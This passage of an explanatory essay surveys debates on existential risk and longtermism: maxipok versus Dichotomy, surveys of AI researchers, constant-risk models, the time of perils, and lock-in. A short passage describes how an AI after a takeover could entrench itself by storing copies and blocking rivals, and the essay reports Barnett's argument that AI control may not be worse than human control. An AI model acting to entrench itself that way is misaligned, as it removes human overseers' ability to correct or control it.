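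Critics reply that Barnett has reversed the burden of proof. We know that human lives can be worth living, but we do not know whether an AI's life has any value. Uncertainty about the size of that value does not imply that it equals ours on average. They also argue that humans care about many things that nobody can fully list, so an AI that did not get its values from humans would probably create a future we would consider much worse.

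Barnett asks whose values "ours" are. The values of an individual, the present generation and the human species all differ, and he suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the preference can sound. Some critics prefer a human future and see nothing wrong with that. They can still want to delay AI, but they have to defend the delay with a preference that an impartial utilitarian need not share.

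## The view that many lasting futures lie between the best and the worst

Barnett and his critics disagree about the value of a future under AI control. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that futures in which humanity avoids every existential catastrophe may also differ greatly in value. A civilization could last for billions of years and be only 20, 50 or 95 percent as good as it could have been. If people today can influence which of these futures comes about, Bostrom's maxipok rule omits something important, because it is based only on the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

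### Small changes that last

Beckstead (2013) made an early version of this case in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. Saving a child's life benefits the child directly, and it may also speed up development very slightly. Some actions instead cause what Beckstead calls a trajectory change, a lasting difference to how the future unfolds. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else soon would have, so Edison mostly made it arrive sooner. The US Constitution, however, could easily have been different, and it is now hard to change.

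Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change. Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up development or helping people directly, but Beckstead points out that this doesn't show reducing the risk matters more than every other trajectory change. Preventing extinction is clearly better than making the future one millionth better, but a bigger problem isn't always the better one to work on, because it may be harder to solve or already have plenty of people working on it.

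In the invented units used earlier, suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of a future worth 100. A reform that permanently made that future 1 percent better would add 0.8 units, as much as raising the chance from 80 to 80.8 percent. Beckstead thinks this favors broad efforts such as improving education, science and political systems, because nobody can predict which small changes will last. He doesn't consider the matter settled.

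Bostrom replied in an email, which Beckstead published with the essay. He warned that anyone who keeps weakening a principle to make it more likely to be correct ends up with "do what is best", which is safe but useless. He added that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, including getting permanently stuck in a radically worse condition. He conceded that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. If they vary by degrees, he wrote, people need "a more complicated calculation".

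Bostrom gave two reasons for expecting a sharp division: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilizations might gradually approach the best possible course. Beckstead agreed that a lot depends on the second reason. He added that unless we can be highly confident in it, Bostrom's argument alone can't show that reducing existential risk matters more than other trajectory changes.

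### An action's two effects

MacAskill and Assadi provide the more complicated calculation in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value is *P* times *K*, and the action changes it by

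(*Pₓ* − *P_b*)*K_b* + *Pₓ*(*Kₓ* − *K_b*)

The first term, which is the only one maxipok includes, is the value of making a catastrophe less likely. The second is the value of making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the difference with a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5 percent worse at all later times. If the baseline future is worth 100, the calculation is:

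| Effect of the world government | Calculation | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction becomes less likely | (1.00 − 0.99) × 100 | +1 |
| The surviving future gets worse | 1.00 × (95 − 100) | −5 |
| Total | | −4 |

The world government is justified under maxipok, although it makes the future worse in expectation. It would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of more than 5 percent.

Maxipok gives the wrong answer only when the loss is both moderate and lasting. If the government fell after a thousand years and left no trace, the loss would be only a few millionths of a unit in a future lasting a billion years, and the plan would rightly pass maxipok. If "5 percent worse" instead meant a 5 percent chance that the government would ruin the future completely, and no harm otherwise, the average loss would be the same, but the plan would fail maxipok because the risk of existential catastrophe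 would rise from 1 to 5 percent.

Supporters of maxipok can reply that such losses are rare. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy: possible futures cluster at near-zero or near-best value, with little in between, and nothing we do can move them out of those two clusters. If Dichotomy is true, differences within each cluster are small, and people can change the odds of catastrophe, then the second term in the formula is always small.

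If Dichotomy is false, a delay could be worthwhile even if it didn't make catastrophe less likely. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that postponing advanced AI could give humanity more time to deliberate before it makes irreversible decisions. If a ten-year delay left the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 80 percent but made the surviving future 2 percent better, it would add about 1.6 units, far more than the 0.01 units lost by starting late.

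### Whether surviving societies would grow alike

MacAskill and Assadi consider three defenses of Dichotomy, the first of which is Bostrom's suggestion that good civilizations approach the best course. They compare it to gravity. An object that comes close enough to a planet falls into orbit or hits the surface, and one that stays far enough away escapes. Similarly, any civilization good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 percent.

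They reply with the example of an immortal dictator who rules the whole world. The dictator might find out what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Competition would not force the dictator to change. The example shows that convergence isn't inevitable, but a defender of Dichotomy only needs to show that it is very likely.

One argument that it is likely starts from how people spend money as they get richer. Suppose the next dollar someone spends on themselves is worth $1,000 divided by what they have already spent on themselves, while a dollar spent on doing good is always worth one. They will spend the first $1,000 on themselves and everything after that on doing good. With $2,000 they give away half, and with $1 million they give away 99.9 percent. If future people are immensely rich, they could spend nearly all their resources on doing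 good even if their wish to do so is weak.

MacAskill and Assadi answer that other wishes can also be insatiable. Some people might want to live as long as possible or collect as many galaxies as they can. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Even people who spend almost everything on their moral ideals might have the wrong ideals and, for example, build endless temples to their god.

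One reader of the paper thinks moral ideals might still converge. People who want to do whatever is right, whatever that turns out to be, could agree more and more as they share evidence and arguments. But the reader grants that people with fixed aims wouldn't converge this way. Someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows could agree on every fact and still want different things.

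Even a high chance of convergence leaves room for improvement. Suppose 90 percent of surviving societies would reach a value of 100 and the rest would get stuck at an average of 50, for an overall average of 95. With a 1 percent risk of extinction, eliminating the risk would add about one unit, while getting every surviving society to 100 would add about five. With a 20 percent risk, the gains would be 19 and 4 units. Someone who expects convergence therefore has good reason to concentrate on extinction if they think it is quite likely, but less reason if they think it is unlikely. These figures measure only the possible gains, and one might be much harder to achieve than the other.

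### Whether value has an upper limit

Another defense is that a nearly ideal future may be easy to achieve. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia with a hundred billion happy people alive at any time, free choice of how to live, advanced science, no war and a restored natural world. Most people would think this had a large part of the value of the best possible future. They would not accept a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction for a 0.1 percent chance of something better.

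In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate, MacAskill gives a similar example with less extreme odds. The choice is between a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a utopia 20 times as large. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble is worth twice as much in expectation. MacAskill thinks it would be a problem for a moral theory to recommend the gamble.

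A theory with an upper limit on value can avoid recommending the gamble on a larger utopia. Suppose the limit is 1 and the smaller utopia already has a value of 0.96. The gamble can't be worth more than 0.1, however large the other utopia is. On this view, most civilizations that survive and go reasonably well end up near the limit, as Dichotomy requires.

But the limit must be low enough for most surviving civilizations to get close to it, and high enough that the world isn't close to it already, since otherwise a long future would add little. A limit also makes our choices depend on strangers we can't affect. If alien civilizations already contain a million times as much well-being as we could ever create, our contribution moves the total only slightly along the curve. Over such a short stretch the curve is almost straight, so doubling our contribution nearly doubles the difference we make,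 just as it would without a limit.

MacAskill and Assadi's other objection is that if badness has no limit, bad futures can vary enormously in value instead of clustering near zero. Making a wonderful society ten times larger may not make it anything like ten times better, but doing the same to a society of people in constant agony does seem to make it many times worse. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so if one good solar system were nearly as good as a future can be, even a minuscule chance that suffering would fill all the others could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Supporters of maxipok want humanity to survive, so they can hardly rely on a theory with that result.

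These objections make an upper limit a poor defense of Dichotomy, but having no limit is also uncomfortable. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill says that classical utilitarianism's preference for such gambles seems to him the worst of its problems. He adds that theories on which extra value diminishes are also very problematic, and that he isn't excited about any positive view.

### Whether the best things are in a class of their own

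The last of the three defenses is that the best way to use matter and energy may be thousands of times better than almost anything people are likely to do with them. This defense requires neither convergence nor a limit. MacAskill and Assadi call the ideal product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilization devoted to making it would be enormously valuable, and any other would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

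One bad argument for this view is that almost every future civilization will be worthless because almost every possible arrangement of matter is. The conclusion doesn't follow, because future people will choose deliberately how to use resources, and what matters is how good their likely uses are. Similarly, General Motors makes working cars even though almost every possible arrangement of metal fails to make one.

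Evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly.

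MacAskill and Assadi also describe a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most people would probably take the guarantee, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. But they may be failing to imagine how good an experience could be. Humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible, so other minds might be capable of far greater joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about how much better the best possible experience would be.

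If the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than the rest, a peaceful and happy civilization that never made valorium would have lost nearly all its potential, so it would be in the bottom cluster along with extinction. Preventing extinction would then achieve little unless people also steered civilization towards the best uses of its resources. Someone who uses this defense can keep maxipok, but has to give up the idea that it mostly means keeping humanity alive and in control.

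### Divided resources and divided opinions

MacAskill and Assadi also have two objections to Dichotomy that apply whichever defense of it someone prefers. One is that different groups may end up sharing the future's resources. Suppose a future devoted entirely to valorium is worth 100, but groups that make valorium control only 30 percent of all star systems and the others produce almost nothing of value. That future is worth about 30. Raising the first groups' share to 31 percent would add one unit of value, as much as eliminating a 1 percent risk of losing a future worth 100. This example leaves open how long such a division could last.

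A reader objects that dividing resources among a vast number of groups could make Dichotomy more plausible, because differences between the groups would average out. The arithmetic partly supports this. If 10,000 equally large groups each had an independent 30 percent chance of making valorium, the total share would almost always be between 29 and 31 percent. Futures would then cluster around 0 and 30 percent. But if better moral education before space settlement raised every group's chance to 40 percent, the upper cluster would move to 40 percent. Dichotomy also says that no action can move the upper cluster, and averaging gives no reason to believe that.

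The other objection is that nobody knows which of these theories is right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that all surviving futures are worth about 100, and a 50 percent chance that they are spread evenly between 0 and 100. They should then give a surviving future a 40 percent chance of being worth between 10 and 90, which is a lot for a range that is supposed to be empty.

This means that even someone fairly confident in Dichotomy should hesitate to support the world government. Suppose the government adds one unit of value either way, but also does five units of lasting harm if Dichotomy is false. The plan is then worthwhile only if the chance that Dichotomy is true is above 80 percent.

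A defender might answer that we should give Dichotomy extra weight because much more is at stake if it is true. MacAskill and Assadi reply that philosophers don't agree on how to compare amounts of value across moral theories, and that some methods let very unlikely theories dominate. Suppose we give a 10 percent chance to a theory on which the best things are a thousand times better than ordinary ones, a 1 percent chance to a multiple of 100,000, and a 0.1 percent chance to a multiple of ten billion. Multiplied by their chances, these come to 100, 1,000 and ten million. The least likely theory dominates, and a still more extreme one could dominate that. A defender who wants extra weight for Dichotomy has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't give even more weight to more extreme theories.

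Some people defend maxipok without Dichotomy, arguing that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raises this worry in Tremlett's symposium, saying that changes to values and institutions seem much more likely to fade unless some event locks them in. MacAskill thinks such lock-in is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, while Mogensen's first reaction is that extinction is at least as likely. If the effects of everything but extinction did fade, the right rule would be narrower than maxipok, since it would not cover permanent tyranny. It might also exclude an AI takeover, because MacAskill and Assadi count a civilization of AIs that replaced us as originating with humans.

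### Whether a rule of thumb can be refuted

Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best, but MacAskill and Assadi test a strict version of it. In that version, for the decisions that matter most for the long run, any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Some readers therefore think MacAskill and Assadi are attacking a claim Bostrom never made. One reader argues that a heuristic can only be more or less reliable than the alternatives, not true or false, so one failure doesn't refute it.

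The same reader suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most things that could lock civilization into a worse future might leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had, and so would count as existential catastrophes. Suppose that eight out of ten possible lock-ins leave 5 percent of the value and the other two leave 70 percent. If all ten are equally likely, the eight drastic ones account for about 93 percent of the expected loss. Someone following Maxipok would then still focus on most of the expected loss, even though the strict form of Dichotomy would be false.

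Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Another reader notes that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill accepts that preventing extinction has more potential supporters, and sees this as a reason for some people to work on other things. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, he says, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills all Americans would be worth over $1 trillion to them. Others in the debate doubt that a figure officials use for small safety measures applies to extinction. Still, few people are working on how humanity should use other star systems.

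The reply shows that the world-government example alone doesn't refute maxipok. The facts about value still matter, however, because how often the rule gives good advice depends on how many important choices involve moderate, lasting losses. The rule is least reliable when a policy reduces the risk of catastrophe by concentrating power. For example, people who propose putting all advanced AI under one authority need to estimate both the first and second terms in the formula.

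MacAskill and Assadi's replacement is harder to use. They recommend working on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. These include the rights of digital minds and the rules for dividing up space. But nobody can reliably tell whether a treaty on space would change the value of the next billion years by 0.1 percent or not at all. This gives some support to Bostrom's complaint that more accurate principles can be less helpful.

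### What AI researchers expected

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked the researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to assign probabilities to five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

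The median researcher surveyed gave the extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance, and the mean was 9 percent. About 38 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent. Many expected neither clear success nor clear failure. Although 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Of all respondents, 64 percent gave some probability to both extremes.

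Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compare these answers with earlier ones. The median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5 percent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 that used the same five outcomes and found medians of 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2 percent, from best to worst. The medians for the three middle outcomes add up to 53 percent, compared with 22 percent for the two extremes, though medians need not total 100.

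These figures are several years old. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) warns that survey results can go out of date within a few years because AI and opinions about it change quickly. Respondents were gloomier in Epoch AI's more recent *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, where three-quarters gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. But Epoch AI describes them as roughly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety, so the difference may come from who answered rather than from a change in opinion.

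Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording of the question. Only 15 percent of the researchers they contacted for their own survey took part, and expertise in AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting.

The researchers who gave substantial probability to the middle outcomes evidently didn't expect AI to be either wonderful or ruinous. But even perfect forecasts in these five categories would not show whether Dichotomy is true, because the categories don't indicate how far apart the outcomes are in value. The survey's example of an extremely good outcome is rapid growth in human flourishing, which could describe MacAskill's utopia confined to one solar system. That future is close to the best possible if value has a low upper limit, but it may be worth less than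 a billionth of a civilization spread across 10²² stars if value grows in proportion to size. Two researchers could therefore agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether most of the possible value has been lost.

A question's time horizon also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that forecast AI's overall effect on society by 2040. A society that is doing moderately well in 2040 might still be on its way to either extreme, so a forecast of moderate effects by that year would be compatible with Dichotomy. None of these surveys included a question about how much people could improve a future that avoids catastrophe, which the second term in MacAskill and Assadi's formula measures.

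## Whether any outcome is final

Extinction is clearly final, at least for the species that dies out. The other usual end states last only as long as something keeps them in place.

### What would keep each end state in place

Human extinction is irreversible, but another civilization might still arise. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers a disaster that kills all humans but spares most other mammals. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would evolve that could rebuild civilization before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he sees about a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50 percent, a quarter of such extinctions would leave the region permanently empty. Someone who expects the replacements to be as good as us should therefore value preventing human extinction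 about 75 percent less than they would if nobody could replace us.

After a takeover, an AI could protect its position by storing copies of itself and stopping anyone from building a rival. Humanity's loss of control might then be permanent, but the AI's civilization could still get better or worse.

Dictatorships have so far depended on people who age, quarrel over succession and lose wars. A permanent one would need technology that removed these weaknesses.

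A technological plateau near today's level would need constant enforcement, which Bostrom doubts people could keep up. A plateau at the highest attainable level would not need enforcement, because once a civilization had discovered essentially everything it could, no new invention could upset it.

A flourishing civilization would have to keep avoiding fatal wars, accidents and coups. Its freedom might make this harder, because people could use it to ruin their institutions as well as improve them.

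Some of these states could last extremely long without being permanent. A state with a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year lasts a million years on average. That is long enough for most purposes, but not for an argument about where civilization finally ends up, because a constant chance of leaving a state makes leaving it eventually certain. Bostrom's cycles of collapse would end for the same reason.

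### A good state that leaks

The earlier model with two exits gave civilization an 80 percent chance of reaching a good end state that never failed. Suppose instead that the good state has a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, and that failure means ruin. The good state then lasts 1,000 years on average, and every path eventually ends in ruin. Someone who compared policies only by their end states would have to rank them all equal.

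The policies differ greatly in how many good years people can expect:

| Yearly chances before the good state (invented) | Chance of reaching it | Yearly chance that it fails | Expected good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% good, 1% ruin | 80% | 0.1% | 800 |
| 2% good, 1% ruin | 67% | 0.1% | about 670 |
| 4% good, 1% ruin | 80% | 0.05% | 1,600 |

Now the time civilization spends in the good state matters more than its final state, and that time depends partly on how long the good state lasts. Starting from the first row, guaranteeing that civilization reaches the good state would add only 200 good years, while halving the yearly chance of failure would add 800.

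If the good state's failure sent civilization back to the start instead of ruining it, people could try again. With 80 percent odds of success on each attempt, they would reach the good state four times on average, for a total of 4,000 good years. With 67 percent odds, they would reach it twice, for a total of 2,000. Either policy would still eventually end in ruin.

### What constant risk does to the value of the future

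Thorstad applies similar reasoning to existential risk in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he credits to Ord. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the value of every century that humanity might survive gives

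*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20 percent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If *r* is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't affect later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which includes the century itself and everything that may follow. Multiplying the two cancels *r*, so the gain is *f* × *v*.

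Halving this century's risk gains half a century whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent per century. At 20 percent, halving it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. At 2 percent, halving it adds one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only one century.

That would still be an enormous benefit by ordinary standards. In Bostrom's Earth-bound scenario, one century contains a billion lives, but that is only a ten-millionth of the 10¹⁶ he thinks are at stake.

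Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, explains why such estimates can mislead. The one-in-100-million reduction in risk in Bostrom's calculation is larger than it sounds, because humanity would have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years only if the risk in each century were below about two in a million. Many people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, roughly a hundred thousand times that limit.

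Later centuries might also be far more valuable than this one, perhaps because more people will be alive. *High risk, low reward* includes a model in which value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, so the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one and the hundredth a hundred times as much. If the risk is 20 percent per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth would then add as much value as half of this century. If value instead grew with the square of the number of centuries, the reduction would add as much as 4.5 centuries at today's value. With a risk of 0.2 percent per century, the gain would be 50 centuries in the first case and nearly 50,000 in the second. Growth therefore strengthens the case for reducing existential risk most when the risk is already low.

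### The time of perils

If risk is high today, the stakes can be astronomical only if risk later falls a long way and stays low. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilizations on many planets inventing the means to destroy themselves. Some would learn restraint and "safely pass through the time of perils", and others would perish. The time of perils hypothesis is that humanity is in this dangerous period now and will be much safer if it survives.

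Thorstad grants that this could make reducing risk extremely valuable, provided that the danger is brief and the later risk very low. His figures show how much it would be worth to reduce this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent, measured in centuries at today's value:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
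| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

If risk never fell, the gain would be 0.1 centuries. The gain would be almost as small if the danger lasted a long time, because humanity would be unlikely to reach the safe period whatever it did this century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. They should do a great deal to improve their odds if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

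Thorstad then considers three reasons to expect risk to fall. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds that Sagan and Ord say little about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. Another is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less need for extra consumption. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the feared risks come from new technology. Some safety technology is itself dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids from Earth could also direct them towards it.

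The third reason is that settling space would protect humanity from disasters on any one planet. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but those are a small part of the risk. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop a superintelligence that had already taken over Earth. A reader of his forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a colony would protect better against an engineered pandemic, which would have to reach Mars without warning and then spread between sealed habitats.

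In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage existential risks. That omission matters because people who think superintelligence will settle humanity's future often have something similar in mind. *Duration of the time of perils* attributes a broader argument to Carl Shulman, who expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. For example, cheap detection and sterilization could stop pandemics, aligned AI could block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

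### One danger or many

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, questions the assumption that the risk is constant. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, used a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent, the same rate as in the leaking-state example. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The critique describes the 100-year figure as plausible and the 10,000-year figure as much too low.

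It distinguishes risks that persist from risks that accompany a transition. Each year with nuclear weapons brings another chance of nuclear war, but humanity may have to survive the development of superintelligence only once. If that goes well, much of the danger may be over, although rival AIs could still pose a threat. Superintelligence may also be impossible, in which case humanity doesn't face that risk.

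We may also be unsure what the constant rate is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that risk is equally likely to be 20 percent per century forever or 0.1 percent per century forever. The future is then worth about 500 centuries on average. If we instead put the average risk of about 10 percent into Thorstad's formula, we get only nine centuries. The results differ because a future with the high rate probably ends within a few centuries, so nearly all the chance of long-term survival comes from the low rate.

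Survival would also be evidence about which world we live in. After ten centuries, survivors could be about 90 percent sure they lived in the safer one. Their estimate of the risk per century would have fallen from 10 to 2 percent, although neither world's actual risk had changed.

But this uncertainty doesn't make it more valuable to reduce this century's risk by a given fraction. Halving the risk gains half a century whether the world is dangerous or safe, so the average gain is also half a century. One commenter on Thorstad's forum post warns against combining the large reduction in risk from the dangerous world with the long future from the safe one. The gain is astronomical only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

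The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that we don't need to be confident that we live in such a world, because even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. In the most favorable case in Thorstad's table, a 1 percent chance of gaining 160 centuries is worth 1.6 centuries, 16 times the gain under constant risk. But a one-in-a-million chance of the same gain would add almost nothing.

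Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that people can't simply assign the hypothesis a probability of 1 percent, because it combines several strong claims. Risk must be very high now, fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more, and then stay low for a million years or longer. He compares it to a "time of carols" hypothesis, on which everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols. Neither hypothesis deserves much weight without evidence, however high its stakes.

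Yetter-Chappell answers that the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols. He adds that Thorstad's original paper called the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, which doesn't show that its probability is negligible. He is right about the logic, because an inconclusive case can leave a probability of 1 percent or much more. But that probability still needs support, and the best support would be an account of how AI could keep civilization safe for a very long time. Technology that could protect a good society for a million years, however, might do the same for a tyranny.

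### How a society could lock itself in

MacAskill thinks lock-in doesn't require that change be impossible. A society's rulers might always be able to change it but never want to. He favors a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the future becomes locked in when great uncertainty about it narrows to a much smaller range of possibilities. A society could therefore be locked in even if its government kept changing, as long as those changes followed a narrow range of paths.

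Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, could preserve a constitution indefinitely. In Forethought's summary, a dominant power would first train an AGI to uphold the constitution, then either give it control of the police and armed forces or make those forces' AI systems obey it. The dominant power would store copies of the AGI in many places in case some were destroyed. As the working systems learned and changed, the original AGI could check that they still had the same goals. This would be like asking James Madison what the US Constitution meant instead of relying on later judges. Countries could enforce treaties the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's AI systems.

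Backups would protect such a system well against accidents. If each of ten copies had an independent 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of losing all ten that year would be one in 10²⁰. But backups wouldn't help if every copy had the same flaw. The system would also depend on alignment. Rulers who couldn't reliably give an AGI their goals couldn't use it to preserve those goals, though they might lock in something else by accident.

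Other technologies could remove the usual causes of political change. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, living indefinitely and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. A regime might instead design its citizens to support it, so that it wouldn't need to watch for rebels. People might also modify their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakable.

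A ruler wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. A ruler who was secure for ten years could use that time to become secure for another 20, then for another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, for illustration, that each stage has a 10 percent chance of failing. The regime then has about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten stages, which would last more than 10,000 years in total. If the chance of failure instead started at 10 percent and halved with each stage, the regime would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

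Lock-in could also happen without a single ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi give several reasons to expect defense to be easier. Attackers would have to hit targets light years away, while defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever an invader hoped to capture. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups that were strongest when settlement began would get most of the resources, while an auction would favor the richest. Later trade could move star systems between owners, but the first allocation would still strongly influence who owned them.

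Space settlement could begin soon after the development of advanced AI. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

Castles and trenches also favored defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. Star systems would stay secure only if nobody invented an effective way to attack them, so the argument works best for a civilization that has nothing important left to invent. Nobody can yet test whether the defenders' advantage would last until then, or whether a world divided among many powers would be stable in the meantime.

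### Whether everything else washes out

Supporters of the wash-out view share Mogensen's worry that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. Empires, religions and constitutions have changed constantly, and people who tried to lock in a particular future have usually failed. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still settles in one slot. He argues that mortality, new inventions and foreign rivals have kept societies changing, and that AI could stop all three from doing so.

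The analogy shows how lock-in could happen, but a society has to maintain its own lock-in. A constitution that nobody can change may prevent people from dealing with a danger its makers didn't foresee, but one flexible enough to allow this may also let the society's values drift. Even if a lock-in avoided both problems well enough to have only a 1 percent chance of failing in each million years, it would have a 0.004 percent chance of lasting a billion years.

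It would still last about 100 million years on average. Anyone who cares about time spent in a state should consider that an enormous effect, even though it eventually disappears. The wash-out view is therefore much stronger as a claim about the final state than as a claim about what matters before then.

MacAskill also questions whether extinction deserves its special status. If another species or an alien civilization might replace us, preventing extinction affects who occupies our region of space, not only whether anyone does. To know whether preventing it is good, we have to judge whether a human civilization would be better than its replacements. An AI takeover raises the same problem, as Barnett argues.

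An effect has to be predictable as well as lasting to guide policy. MacAskill thinks the future could be permanently different depending on whether the United States or China became dominant after the creation of superintelligence. But if nobody could tell which would lead to the better future, this difference would give us no reason to prefer either. Someone who accepts the wash-out view might say that we can never make such judgments about the distant future. They would then have no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, unless they thought the AI's civilization would die out sooner than ours.

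## Whether a recoverable catastrophe changes the final odds

A disaster that humanity survives can affect the distant future even if it makes no outcome permanent, because it may leave the survivors better or worse at handling superintelligence.

Suppose civilization has an 80 percent chance of a good end state without a disaster, as in the earlier examples, and a 95 percent chance of rebuilding if a disaster strikes. After a disaster, its overall chance of a good end state is 95 percent of the rebuilt world's chance.

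| The rebuilt world (invented numbers) | Its odds of a good end state | Overall chance after the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Much like the old one | 80% | 76% |
| Poorer and more suspicious | 60% | 57% |
| More careful | 90% | 85.5% |

The disaster leaves the overall chance unchanged only if the rebuilt world's odds are 80/95, or about 84 percent.

The loss from a survivable disaster is four percentage points in the first row and 23 in the second. People who say that such disasters hardly matter are thinking of the first row. A 10 percent chance of the disaster in the second row is about as bad for the long run as a 3 percent chance of immediate extinction.

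The disaster is still bad in the third row. It would kill people, and a world that adopted the same safeguards without it would have a 90 percent chance instead of 85.5 percent.

Poor odds after an AI disaster may also be a sign that developers were careless all along, in which case preventing the disaster would not bring the odds back to 80 percent.

### Who would survive a collapse

The 95 percent figure is invented, but there is some evidence about survival. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has studied whether a collapse of civilization would lead to extinction within about a generation. Rodriguez defines a collapse as an event in which nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communication and government systems stop working for more than six months.

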